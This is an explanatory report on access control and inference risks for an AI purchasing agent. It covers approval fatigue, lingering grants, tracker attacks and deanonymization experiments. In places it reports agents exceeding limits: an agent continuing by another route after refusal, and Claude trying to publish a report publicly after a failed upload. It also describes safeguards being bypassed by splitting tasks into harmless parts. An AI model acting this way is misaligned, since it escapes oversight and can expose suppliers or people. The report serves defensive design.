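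Until MCP fills this gap, WorkOS advises developers to tie each approval to a specific person, a fresh login and the exact operation, and to let the agent use it only once. If the approval didn't specify the exact operation, an agent could obtain it to read about supplier 407 and use it to read about supplier 212. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on this kind of substitution, called approval laundering.

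An MCP server can pause a call and direct a person to a web page to approve it, but the server has to check who opens the page. Otherwise, a buyer could send the link to someone in compliance, who might approve the request believing it was part of her own work.

### Why people approve too much

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* gives the company's earlier figure as 93 per cent.

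Since most of those prompts are probably harmless, an experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence of carelessness. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent rejected it, and the share fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own projects, but that alone doesn't easily explain the decline over a session.

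People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment with an analysis planned in advance. Participants who reviewed an agent's actions step by step approved 40 per cent of those that went beyond the task. A second group, which used automatic review, approved 46 per cent of the overreaching actions that still reached them. A third group wrote its own rules first and approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions it saw. The groups aren't strictly comparable, because the third group's rules decided which actions it saw.

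These results also suggest how much a second approver would help. If two people each approved 40 per cent of bad requests and judged independently, 16 per cent would get through. If both were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, about 75 per cent would get through. A second approver who simply trusted the first would help even less.

Besides fatigue, automatic approval and uninformative prompts also weaken users' review of an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents in which agents damaged or mishandled files. Problems with users' review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell them enough to judge. For instance, one prompt for permission to run a setup script didn't show what the script would do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction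 Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

An agent that can argue its own case in the prompt may mislead the approver by leaving out relevant facts. For example, "Production will stop on Friday unless you confirm the reason for this hold" may be accurate, but it doesn't mention that the agent couldn't do anything with the reason. The request form reduces this risk by putting the firm's own records first and marking the agent's sentence as unchecked.

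Compliance officers would see far fewer requests than programmers do, and some evidence suggests that people look more closely at questions that are rarer and more meaningful. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3 per cent of its permission prompts. Many of the rejected plans were probably turned down over quality rather than safety, but the rejections suggest that the users had read them.

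An agent that is refused access may try another route. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes an interviewee who refused several requests, watched the agent carry on by another approach, and could no longer tell whether it respected the intended limit. Similarly, when Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive at Anthropic, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A purchasing agent that is denied the reason for a hold might search old emails for it or ask another department's assistant. The host should therefore record which fact the agent was refused, and alert compliance if the agent looks for it elsewhere.

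### Grants that outlast the task

Many programs offer an "always allow" button, which turns one approval into a lasting permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that some coding agents distinguish a single approval from one that lasts for a session or longer. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of Claude Code users have switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. The manufacturer's form should have no "always allow" option. If compliance approves the same request twenty times, the firm should reconsider the table of permitted data, where everyone can see the change.

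Temporary access can also become permanent because nobody removes it. Delinea (2026), a company that sells access-control software, surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders in eight countries, at organisations that use AI and have at least 500 employees. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that 42 per cent of these leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended. Some organisations left credentials active until an audit, and others relied on employees to disconnect the tools.

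Delinea also found that 87 per cent of the leaders said an AI tool or agent had accessed sensitive data beyond its intended scope in the past year. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?* adds that about three-quarters of them had confirmed it. Only 36 per cent of leaders could always trace such access to the person who had authorised it, and 76 per cent of the other employees had bypassed an approval process. Delinea sells a remedy, so it benefits from alarming answers. The 42 per cent figure on automatic removal is probably among the more reliable, because a respondent can check whether a system removes access automatically, whereas "beyond its intended scope" depends on what somebody intended. Access does not necessarily stay open in all of those organisations, because some remove it by hand.

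Auth0 describes a design in which an application creates permissions for a task and deletes them when the task is complete. If the deletion fails, the permissions remain. Writing the end time into the token is safer, because access then stops unless somebody renews it.

To end a grant early, for example because the buyer has left the tender, the firm has to stop the agent as well as cancel its token. Help Net Security notes that some organisations can revoke credentials immediately but take longer to end the agent's session, and the agent may keep working until they do. In October, Delinea (2026) reported from a separate survey of 1,000 finance leaders that agents had kept running after the people who deployed them left the organisation. A grant should therefore also end when the buyer or the approver changes jobs.

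An agent may also start sub-agents to do parts of its work. If each sub-agent inherits the full token, they all get the access that was granted to one agent. Scott argues that a sub-agent should get only the access it needs for its part, and only until the task ends. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would prohibit agents from delegating without approval unless the delegation has an expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants.

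A sub-agent's token has to expire no later than the grant it comes from. If a grant ends at 11:20 and the agent passes it on at 11:15 in a token that lasts 15 minutes, the sub-agent keeps access until 11:30. The identity service should cap the second token at 11:20 or refuse to issue it. Neither measure prevents the agent from telling the sub-agent what it has read, which is another reason to use each grant in a separate session.

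### Whether a person should approve every step

Two US officials disagreed about human review in October 2026. Phogat wanted a person always in the loop, but Rojas doubted that agencies had the staff for it. According to MeriTalk, Rojas would instead have the tools do the work and report back to employees, while the agency restricted the tools' privileges and monitored them continuously. Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal added that the employees responsible for an agent need a "kill switch".

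Some experimental evidence supports Phogat's position. Among the first 94 participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, step-by-step approval blocked 25 percentage points more overreach than rules the participants had written in advance. People apparently recognise a bad action more easily than they foresee one. A person can also notice something no rule covers, such as a supplier asking for payment to a new country.

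A rough calculation illustrates Rojas's objection. If each of the manufacturer's 5,000 yearly orders takes 40 tool calls, the agent makes 200,000 calls a year. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take about 1,667 hours, roughly one full-time job. The reviewer would face about 800 prompts a day, and Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing after 50 prompts.

Requests for wider access are much rarer. About one order in ten is put on hold, or 500 a year. Even if each of those orders led to a request and compliance spent ten minutes on it, the total would be about 83 hours a year. Rojas's approach therefore suits calls within the agent's scope, where the enforcement point already applies the data owners' decisions, and Phogat's suits any call that would widen that scope.

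Automatic review could take over some of the work between these two. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* classed screening by risk as the only method that promised both high security and little fatigue, but found no product that used it. Anthropic's classifier, the default for most of its subscribers since August, seems close to such a product. It checks whether an action is destructive or goes beyond what the user asked for. It cannot decide whether compliance should tell a buyer about an unresolved match, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

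### Emergency access

Emergencies put the most pressure on this procedure. In March 2026, Delinea (2026) reported that 59 per cent of organisations in an earlier survey of over 2,000 IT decision-makers lacked a workable alternative to permanent privileged access for AI agents and other automated accounts. Biometric Update's *Pressure to adopt AI has led to critical security gaps for enterprises* quotes the report's remark that "standing access is routinely granted under operational urgency."

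If a valve bursts at three in the morning, the firm may need to check a supplier before compliance opens. It can keep a compliance officer on call, and give a named duty manager an emergency account in case the officer can't be reached. The account would give access only to that supplier's record, alert compliance at once and close after an hour. Compliance would review each use the next day.

The agent should never have an emergency access account, because a supplier or an attacker could fake an emergency with a single email. The duty manager's account should not allow them to release a hold, because under strict liability even a real emergency doesn't excuse ordering from a sanctioned supplier. If nobody can release the hold in time, the duty manager has to buy from a supplier that is clear, even at a higher price, or shut down the production line.

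## How an agent can work out restricted facts from permitted data

The enforcement point acts only when the agent asks to read data, so it doesn't prevent inference, which means working out a restricted fact from permitted data. For the manufacturer, the restricted fact might be that supplier 407 is on hold because of a possible sanctions match. The agent can't open the record of that hold, but it can read 407's price, payment terms and past order dates, which together may reveal much the same thing.

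### Proxy fields

A proxy field is a permitted field whose values correlate with a restricted fact. Payment terms, which the agent needs to compare bids, are an example. If a bank suspects a company of links to a sanctioned person, it may delay the company's payments or cut its credit, and the company may then ask customers to pay in advance.

A stop in orders is often a better clue, because it results from the firm's response to the restricted fact. Suppose supplier 407 sold the firm valves every month until March and has sold it nothing since, though it still offers the lowest price. Something other than price has stopped the orders, possibly a hold.

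A supplier under suspicion may also change its bank or its shipping route. The manufacturer withholds bank details from the agent, but the agent still sees delivery dates. A valve that used to arrive in two weeks may take five once the supplier ships through another country.

Each of these clues has innocent explanations. A supplier may want cash in advance because it is growing fast, lose orders because it delivered late, or change its route to avoid a strike at a port. How much a field reveals also depends on the firm's habits. If a clerk set the reorder quantity of every held supplier to zero to prevent mistaken orders, that field would identify nearly all 100 of them.

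### Combining two clues

All of the manufacturer's records, including the figures in this example, are invented. Of its 1,000 suppliers, 20 are on a sanctions hold.

| Suppliers | On a sanctions hold | Not on one | Probability of a sanctions hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 980 | 20/1,000 = 2% |
| Moved to prepayment | 12 | 49 | 12/61 ≈ 20% |
| Moved to prepayment, and orders stopped despite the lowest quote | 9 | 7 | 9/16 ≈ 56% |

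Sixty per cent of suppliers on a sanctions hold want prepayment, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Few suppliers are on a hold, so one that wants prepayment is still four times as likely not to be on one. The second clue raises the probability of a hold to more than half, even though the agent has read no restricted record.

Suppose stopped orders are about as informative as prepayment, and affect 15 of the 20 suppliers and 60 of the other 980. Based on that clue alone, the probability that a supplier with stopped orders is one of the 20 would be 15/75, or 20 per cent. An owner who reviewed either field separately might reasonably release it. Aggregation is inference that works only when several individually harmless data sets are combined, and it is easy to miss when each department approves its own fields.

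The agent couldn't calculate the 56 per cent, since only compliance knows that 12 of the 20 moved to prepayment, but it could act on the pattern without that figure. If it treated every supplier matching both clues as a sanctions risk, it would pick out 16 companies. It would be right about nine and wrong about seven, and it would miss the other 11 on a sanctions hold. If it ranked the 16 lower without saying why, seven suppliers would lose business even though no one at the firm suspected them.

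The screening service can add to the evidence. If five of the seven are on hold for some other reason, a stopped order for any of the 16 raises the probability to 9/14, or about 64 per cent.

A human buyer with ten years' experience might well draw the same conclusion, and firms have always accepted that. But she handles only some of the suppliers and usually knows she is guessing. An agent can apply the pattern in every tender it works on, and it may present the result in a summary as a finding. Limiting it to one tender at a time makes a list of all 16 harder to assemble, but doesn't protect a supplier bidding in that tender, because the agent is allowed to read that supplier's terms and order history.

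### What the agent knows from outside

Public sanctions lists are another source of evidence for the agent. The firm's unresolved matches are not public, but the agent can sometimes reproduce one, because a name check needs only a supplier's or director's name and a list. If the model has retained a listed name from its training data, it can roughly repeat the check when it reads who signed a quote.

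A model's memory is a poor substitute for a screening program. It doesn't include anyone sanctioned after the training data were collected, and the model may confuse people who share a name. An agent with a web search tool could do much better, because it could find the supplier's directors in a company register, look them up on current sanctions lists, and read news reports about the owners. All this information is public, so a rule that protects only the firm's own records would allow every search.

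Outside knowledge is most revealing when the agent combines it with clues from inside the firm. Suppose 16 suppliers share the same two internal clues, and nine of them are on a sanctions hold. The agent then finds that a director has the same name as a person on a sanctions list at six of those nine suppliers and at one of the other seven. The probability that a supplier with all three clues is on hold would be 6/7, or about 86 per cent.

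The manufacturer can deny this agent a web tool, since comparing bids doesn't require one. It can't remove what the model learned in training.

### Tracker attacks

Researchers studied inference long before language models existed, mainly in databases that publish statistics but keep individual records secret. In *The Tracker: A Threat to Statistical Database Security* (1979), Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed that refusing questions about very small groups almost never protects those records.

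Suppose the compliance department lets the agent ask how many suppliers in a group are on hold, but only if the group contains at least five suppliers and leaves out at least five. Supplier 407 is the firm's only valve maker in Trieste, so the agent can't ask about Trieste valve makers as a group. But the rule allows it to ask about all 30 Italian suppliers, of which four are on hold, and about the 29 that are not Trieste valve makers, of which three are on hold. Only supplier 407 is missing from the second group, so the agent can work out that 407 is on hold.

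This version, which the computer scientist Jan Schlörer had described earlier, depends on knowing enough about the target to find a suitable larger group. Denning and her colleagues introduced a general tracker, which uses almost any large group as padding. Here the padding is the set of suppliers that quote in euros:

1. The agent asks how many holds there are among suppliers that quote in euros or are valve makers in Trieste. The answer is 61.
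2. It asks how many there are among suppliers that do not quote in euros or are valve makers in Trieste. The answer is 40.
3. It asks for the total number of holds, which is 100. If the database refuses a question about every supplier, the agent can ask about the euro group and the non-euro group and add the answers.
4. It calculates 61 + 40 − 100 = 1.

Every supplier except 407 belongs to exactly one of the first two groups. Supplier 407 belongs to both, so adding the two groups' holds counts its hold twice, and subtracting the total for all suppliers leaves only that hold. The same padding works for other targets. Almost all databases have a group that can be used this way, and Denning and her colleagues found that it is usually easy to identify.

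The manufacturer's agent has no access to counts of holds, but an owner might offer such counts as a coarser form of the screening data, for instance so that the agent can report on the supplier base. An enforcement point that checks each call separately would allow the tracker's questions, because none of them breaks a rule on its own.

### Why useful data cannot rule out every disclosure

One response to trackers is to look for a way to publish data without revealing anything about any individual. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed such a standard in 1977, under which access to a database should let nobody learn anything about a person that they couldn't learn without it. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010) that no useful database can meet this standard against every possible kind of outside knowledge.

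The idea behind the proof works for a single supplier. A useful database has to let its users learn something they couldn't already predict. Suppose they learn the number of orders the firm placed with supplier 212 last year, and an outsider considers odd and even numbers equally likely. The secret is whether supplier 407 is on hold, written as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

1. The outsider happens to learn that the order count plus the secret is an even number.
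2. Without the database, this doesn't help, because the order count could be odd or even.
3. With the database, the outsider finds that the count is 37.
4. Since 37 is odd, the secret must be 1, and supplier 407 is on hold.

The database contained nothing about supplier 407. Dwork and Naor's general proof uses the same method, with an encrypted message as the outside knowledge and the useful data as the key.

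A trade newsletter might report that the manufacturer dropped a valve supplier over a sanctions inquiry and last ordered from it in March, without naming the supplier. The order history doesn't show why the orders stopped, but an agent that has both sources can look up which valve supplier's last order was in March and identify the company.

The result shows that some piece of outside knowledge could always expose a secret, but an agent may not have that piece. Some data sets can also still reveal less than others. A firm can make inference much less accurate, but it can't promise that data useful enough for buying valves will never help anyone learn something about a supplier.

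### How an agent differs from a database query

A tracker attack requires someone who wants the secret and plans the questions, but an agent may infer a restricted fact while trying to do something else. If a buyer asks why the firm stopped ordering from the cheapest supplier, a helpful answer would list plausible reasons, which may include a sanctions problem.

A statistical database is also easier to analyse than an agent, because its designer knows which calculations the software performs and can work out what the answers reveal together. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, points out that an agent combines its sources in a neural network whose behaviour nobody has formally specified. The agent may also choose its sources as it works, and the person who receives the answer may not know which ones contributed. Tallam compares the problem to the "mosaic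 effect" in the handling of classified information, in which pieces of information that are harmless separately reveal a secret when combined.

An inferred fact is also harder to detect in an outgoing message. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a procurement agent that needs confidential information, such as stock levels and price limits, to negotiate with suppliers but must not reveal it to them. Software checks each outgoing message against rules on what the agent may share, and could block one revealing that stock of a component is nearly exhausted. A check for known stock figures can compare the message with the stock record. If an agent writes that a supplier "may be facing regulatory difficulties", however, it might have inferred this from late deliveries, so it may not have read any restricted record that the check could compare with the message.

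### Experiments on identifying people

Most experiments on inference by agents have tested whether an agent can identify people in data with the names removed. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest set, starting with re-creations of two well-known privacy failures.

In 2006 Netflix published its customers' film ratings without names, and two researchers later showed how to match the records with outside information about a person's tastes. Ko and colleagues drew three samples of 1,000 Netflix customers. For each target customer, they gave an agent a few of that person's ratings and dates and asked it to find the matching record. They changed half of the ratings by one star and shifted the dates by up to three weeks.

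With only two ratings, an agent running GPT-5 found the right record 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56 to 60 per cent for the original researchers' method, depending on its settings. Claude 4.5 averaged 53 per cent and varied widely between samples, often because it did not narrow several candidates down to one. With eight ratings, both models and the older method were right at least 97 per cent of the time. The agents had only general instructions in plain language, without the carefully designed scoring rules that the older method relies on.

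The other case was AOL's release of its users' search histories, also in 2006. Ko and colleagues selected 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and gave them to a Gemini agent with web access. The researchers could confirm ten of the agent's identifications from public evidence. Since they picked histories that looked promising, ten in 40 is not an estimate of the risk to an average user.

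#### INFERLINK

Neither case shows whether an agent would identify someone without being asked. To test this, Ko and colleagues built INFERLINK, a benchmark in which each task requires two tables of ten records. One table identifies the people in it, the other is anonymous, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five attributes. Two of these, such as how often a customer asks for refunds, are rare enough to narrow the search sharply.

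The researchers wrote three versions of the request for each of 60 pairs of tables, making 180 tasks. One version asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. A second asked the agent to find anyone who appeared in both tables, and a third named a person to look for.

| Request | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business question | 8 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
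| Find anyone who appears in both tables | 51 of 60 | 55 of 60 |
| Find a named person | 51 of 60 | 59 of 60 |

The entries show how often the agent identified the right person. A third model, o4-mini, did so in 24 of 60 tasks when given only the business question. The gap between GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 on that question seems to depend more on how readily each model tried to identify people than on how well it could, because GPT-5 found most of them once the researchers asked it to. GPT-5 also refused more selectively, declining a quarter of the requests to find a named person from places and times, which may have looked like surveillance.

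The results for the business question need careful interpretation because the tasks required the agent to use both tables, and matching the rows is a natural way to do that. Every task also had exactly one true match, whereas real data may contain none, or several people with similar records. Ko and colleagues left the more ambiguous cases for later work. Still, an agent comparing quotes with past orders does similar matching, so the result is relevant to purchasing even if the percentages are not.

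#### Interviews with scientists

In December 2025, Anthropic published interviews its AI system had conducted with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing names and some other details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a language model to find the 24 interviews that discussed published work. An agent with web search then looked for matching publications and rated its confidence in each. Li checked the seven highest-rated matches and accepted six. In some cases, the match led to a single-author thesis, which identified the scientist.

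Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. The clues were details of methods, timelines and teams, which participants often gave in reply to the interviewer's follow-up questions. In several interviews, no single answer was enough. Li got around the models' safeguards by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks. According to Northeastern University (2026), Anthropic responded that the participants had agreed to publication and that it hadn't attributed any response to an individual.

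Ko and colleagues also identified six scientists in these interviews, though nobody knows whether they were the same six. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 33 interviews. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. In all three studies, the researchers had to judge most matches by hand because they had no list of the true names.

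Another test by Lermen and colleagues gave firmer evidence. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers, and gave an agent a summary of each user's posts. The agent correctly named 226 users, misidentified 25 and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The researchers point out that people who link to their own profiles are probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

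A further experiment, by Lermen and colleagues, indicates that language models have made it easier to pick the right match from a list of candidates. They matched forum users with LinkedIn profiles, using a threshold at which 99 per cent of accepted matches were correct. A search for similar profiles found 4.4 per cent of the true matches, and the share rose to 45.1 per cent when a model then reasoned about the best candidates. Similarly, a supplier's prepayment terms are easy to look up, and much of the risk that an agent will work out restricted facts comes from the model's ability to relate those terms to everything else it has read.

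### Evidence from business data

Some of the best evidence on companies comes from finance research on a different problem. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini transcripts of earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss its results with investors. They asked the model how likely the rating agency S&P was to downgrade the company's credit. The model's estimates predicted downgrades over the following year. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so the estimates probably didn't come from memorized outcomes.

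Wu and colleagues then repeated the test after software replaced names, numbers, dates and places with placeholders. The estimates became less accurate but still predicted downgrades. Restoring the numbers, or the names of companies and executives, recovered more of the lost accuracy than restoring the places did. A purchasing agent's permitted data are mostly numbers attached to named suppliers.

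Wu and colleagues show that a language model can estimate a company's credit risk from earnings calls that don't state it. Credit risk is closer to a risk score than to a sanctions match, though, and an earnings call contains far more about a company's finances than a quote does. Wu and colleagues also cite research in which models often recognised a company from text that hid its name, so giving suppliers code numbers may not hide who they are.

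The experiment closest to procurement concerns a different secret, the buyer's maximum budget. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) examined whether a seller can infer this budget from the buyer's offers. In one example, an agent with a budget of 3,000 dollars offers 2,600, then 2,850, then 2,950. The shrinking steps suggest a limit near 3,000, even though the agent never states one.

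Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with budgets between 2,000 and 8,000 dollars and trained three ordinary machine-learning programs to estimate the budget from the sequence and timing of offers. Their estimates fell within the permitted margin of error 82 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for a program that always guessed the average. The simulated buyer raised its offers towards its full budget along a fixed mathematical curve, which makes its budget much easier to work out than that of a person who hesitates or bluffs. The test did not use any language models.

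Rani's result also reverses the roles in the running example, because the supplier makes the inference about the buyer. The manufacturer has to consider inferences in both directions, because if its agent negotiates eagerly with every bidder except 407, the people at 407 may work out that something is wrong.

There seems to be no published test of whether a language-model agent can infer a supplier's sanctions or risk status from prices, payment terms and orders. The 56 per cent in the example therefore only illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate of what a firm would find in its own data.

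### From people's identities to suppliers' status

The experiments on people indicate that agents can combine weak clues cheaply, without specially written software, and that some do so without being asked. Both conclusions should also apply to suppliers. The success rates are less likely to carry over, because there are reasons to expect higher rates for suppliers and reasons to expect lower ones.

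Inferring a supplier's status is easier in one respect, because the purchasing agent usually knows which company it is dealing with, while the agents in these studies had to work out whom a record described. Companies also have public records that private individuals don't, such as registered owners and published accounts.

A suspected sanctions hold is harder for an agent to confirm than a suspected identity. An agent that suspects an interview came from a particular scientist can compare it with her papers, but the record of a sanctions hold exists only inside the firm. Much of the accuracy in the identity experiments came from checking candidates against further evidence, so guesses about a hidden status will probably be wrong more often.

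Most suppliers also have no sanctions problem to discover, whereas every INFERLINK task contained a person to find. Suppose 20 of 1,000 suppliers were on a sanctions hold, and an agent judged 90 per cent of suppliers correctly in each group. It would flag 18 of the 20 on hold and 98 of the other 980, so only about 16 per cent of its 116 flags would be right. An agent that is 90 per cent accurate can therefore be wrong about most of the suppliers it flags.

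*InferPriv* (2026) uses a design that would suit suppliers better. An assistant writes a reply using a user's stored memories, and a separate guesser tries to infer a sensitive attribute from the reply alone. The researchers then repeat the test without the memories that concern the attribute. The difference between the two runs shows how much the reply revealed beyond what anybody could have guessed. By contrast, *CI-Work* (2026) tests office agents and counts how often they pass on sensitive entries they have retrieved. A purchasing agent that never retrieved supplier 407's sanctions record could get a perfect score on that measure and still tell a buyer that the supplier is probably under sanctions.

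### Why the general problem is unsolved

Several reviews identify inference as a gap in current protections. Tallam, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, calls preventing it "genuinely unsolved in the general case". Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, name limits on aggregation as one of the two main gaps in authorising agents. Lahjouji and Colaco class access control as a mature way to protect data from agents, but find that it doesn't address inference or leaks that build up over several steps. They also find no benchmark that follows an agent across databases, documents, tools, memory and other agents under a single privacy policy.

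Checking what permitted data could reveal is difficult partly because there are so many combinations. The manufacturer's policy for comparing bids permits 12 kinds of data, counting the order history as one. These can form 4,083 combinations of two or more, and a reviewer would have to work out what each reveals to a reader who may also know the public sanctions lists. The answers can change when a list changes or other information becomes public. For example, a combination that was harmless in April can become revealing in May because a newspaper has published an article about one supplier's owner.

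Blocking a combination of fields doesn't help if the task requires it, and a valve tender requires the same fields that produce the 56 per cent. A tracker attack leaves a suspicious sequence of queries in the log, but an agent making this inference runs only the queries that an honest comparison of bids would need.

It is also hard to tell whether the agent has inferred a restricted fact. If it ranks supplier 407 second, it may have weighed the delivery record, or it may have associated prepayment with trouble and marked the company down. The agent's explanation isn't reliable evidence of which it did. Tallam cites an attack that split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts and succeeded 71 per cent of the time across 14 business scenarios. This suggests that checking steps individually detects little, although only one of the attack's four methods was combining identifying details.

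The manufacturer has a narrower problem than the general one because it knows which 20 suppliers are on a sanctions hold and which fields its agent can read. Compliance can therefore measure how well those fields pick out the 20, which no outside attacker could do. The test would show whether the real figure is nearer to 5 per cent or 56 per cent.

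## Reducing what can be inferred, and what it costs

The manufacturer can try to prevent its purchasing agent from inferring something about a supplier, passing the inference on, or acting on it. The agent is less likely to make the inference if the manufacturer withholds fields, separates data sets, limits queries, adds noise or denies it web access. Information-flow control, checks on messages and contract terms limit where an inference can spread. But an agent that has already inferred that supplier 407 may be a risk could still rank it lower without disclosing why, so the manufacturer also needs rules for ranking bids.

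Users of AI systems seem to make similar distinctions. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own conversations. Some participants wanted wrong inferences corrected or removed. Others didn't mind accurate inferences but wanted to restrict who else could use them. The study is small and concerns individuals, but suppliers have comparable interests.

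### Withholding or coarsening a field

An agent that sees both payment terms and order history can pick out 16 suppliers, of which nine, or 56 per cent, are on a sanctions hold. Suppose the firm withholds the payment terms. The agent still sees which suppliers stopped getting orders despite a low quote, but it can't tell whether those quotes were really the cheapest once interest is counted. It therefore also picks out suppliers that lost orders because they wanted their money early. The group grows to 15 suppliers on a sanctions hold and 140 others, and the probability falls to

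15/155 ≈ 10 per cent.

The firm could instead group the payment terms into two broad classes, payment within 30 days (including prepayment) and later payment. Then 68 suppliers would share both clues, and 12 of them, or about 18 per cent, would be on a sanctions hold.

Coarser payment terms can change which bid wins. In the earlier example, quote A was 100,000 euros payable in 60 days and quote B was 99,000 euros prepaid. After accounting for payment timing, A was about 315 euros cheaper. An agent that sees only whether payment is early or late might assume 15 days for early and 60 for late. It would then value A at 98,685 euros and B at 98,675, and wrongly choose B because it looks ten euros cheaper.

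A service run by the finance department could avoid this error by giving the agent only a price adjusted for payment terms. The agent would rank the bids correctly, but it would also know which past bids were actually the cheapest, so it could infer more from stopped orders than it can without information about terms. The group would contain 75 suppliers, of which 15, or 20 per cent, would be on a sanctions hold.

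The service fails if the agent also sees the original price, because it can then work out the terms, and the probability returns to 56 per cent. Original prices appear in price lists, old orders and suppliers' emails, so the firm would have to replace them everywhere the agent can read.

Another option is to keep the exact terms and withhold the order history. The agent's only clue would then be prepayment, which applies to 12 suppliers on a sanctions hold and 49 others.

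| What the agent receives | On a sanctions hold | Others | Probability | Effect on the comparison of bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact terms and order history | 9 | 7 | 56% | Correct |
| Two classes of terms, and order history | 12 | 56 | 18% | Wrong in some close cases |
| Order history without terms | 15 | 140 | 10% | Overrates suppliers that want early payment |
| Adjusted prices only, and order history | 15 | 60 | 20% | Correct, but other software must handle the real prices |
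| Exact terms without order history | 12 | 49 | 20% | Correct, but other software must choose whom to ask |

Withholding the order history looks like the best choice for this task. The agent needs the payment terms to compare bids, but it doesn't need the order history, because the purchasing system can choose which suppliers to invite and fill in the usual quantities. The system must keep inviting suppliers that are on hold, because otherwise an agent with access to the price lists could notice which ones were missing.

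Making an inference less accurate protects innocent suppliers only if the agent also becomes less willing to act on it. If the agent still marks down every supplier that fits the pattern, it marks down seven innocent suppliers when it has exact terms and order history, but 140 when it has order history alone.

### Separating data that reveal more together

Consultancies faced a similar problem long before AI agents. A consultant who has read one bank's confidential files shouldn't advise its competitor. In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash turned this into an access rule known as the Chinese Wall model, which sorts companies into classes of competitors. In each class, a user may read any one company's files, but she then loses access to the others'.

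A literal reading of the rule would stop the purchasing agent after its first quote, because all the bidders in a valve tender are competitors. The manufacturer could instead apply the rule to kinds of data, so that a session that has read either payment terms or order history can't read the other. This doesn't hinder the agent when it only compares bids. But if a buyer asks why a regular supplier now wants cash in advance and whether the manufacturer has bought less from it, she has to look at both records herself.

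The wall also has to cover copies. If one session writes "no orders from 407 since March" in a note and another session reads it, the second session has both clues. Brewer and Nash anticipated this and restricted where users may write as well as what they may read. A harder problem is identifying the dangerous pair in advance, among the thousands of combinations that the agent's permitted data can form.

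*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes software that could enforce such a rule. When an agent requests a session, the software combines the policies that apply and either issues a time-limited token or rejects the request with an explanation. During the session, it classifies each resource as the agent opens it, records what the agent has accessed, and revokes the session if any of three checks fails. The paper demonstrates these checks on three illustrative scenarios, so it provides little evidence of how often they would interrupt legitimate work.

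The firm should also start each tender in a new session without shared memory. Otherwise the agent could see in January that supplier 407 wants prepayment, see in June that an order to 407 was put on hold, and combine the two. Even with separate sessions, the agent can still draw inferences from the data in a single tender. Separate sessions also make it forget useful things, such as which supplier tends to lower its price when asked. The buyer can put such facts in the request, though she might also pass on a suspicion that way.

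### Query limits, noise and web access

A query limit caps how many records or totals an agent may request. It can help against tracker attacks, which single out one supplier by comparing several overlapping counts. But it does little against inferences from ordinary bids, because the agent needs to look at each bidder only once.

The manufacturer places 5,000 orders a year, or about 20 per working day. With three bidders for each order, the agent has to read about 60 supplier records a day, and a daily limit below that would start to interrupt purchasing. At that rate, the agent could read the records of all 1,000 suppliers in 17 working days if it never read the same one twice.

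Counting reads is still better than relying on a time limit alone. Tallam cites a formal analysis of what agents can do with permissions that have been withdrawn. In that analysis, a faster agent could carry out more unauthorised operations if the permission lapsed after a set time, but not if it lapsed after a set number of operations.

Adding noise means changing data by random amounts. Differential privacy, a formal version of this technique, limits how much adding or removing one record can change the likelihood of any answer. It works well for counts. In the tracker attack described earlier, the agent learned that supplier 407 was on hold by calculating 61 + 40 − 100 = 1. If software changed each count by a random amount of up to 3, the result could range from −8 to 10, while a count of 98 holds instead of 100 would be nearly as useful to a manager. The software has to reuse the same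 noisy answer when the agent repeats a question, or the agent can ask many times and average out the noise.

Noise does far more harm to price comparison, because the differences between bids are small. Suppose the software changes each adjusted price by a random amount of up to 1,000 euros, about one per cent, with every amount equally likely. Quote A is really 315 euros cheaper than quote B, but the probability that B looks cheaper is

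(2,000 − 315)²/(8 × 1,000²) ≈ 35 per cent.

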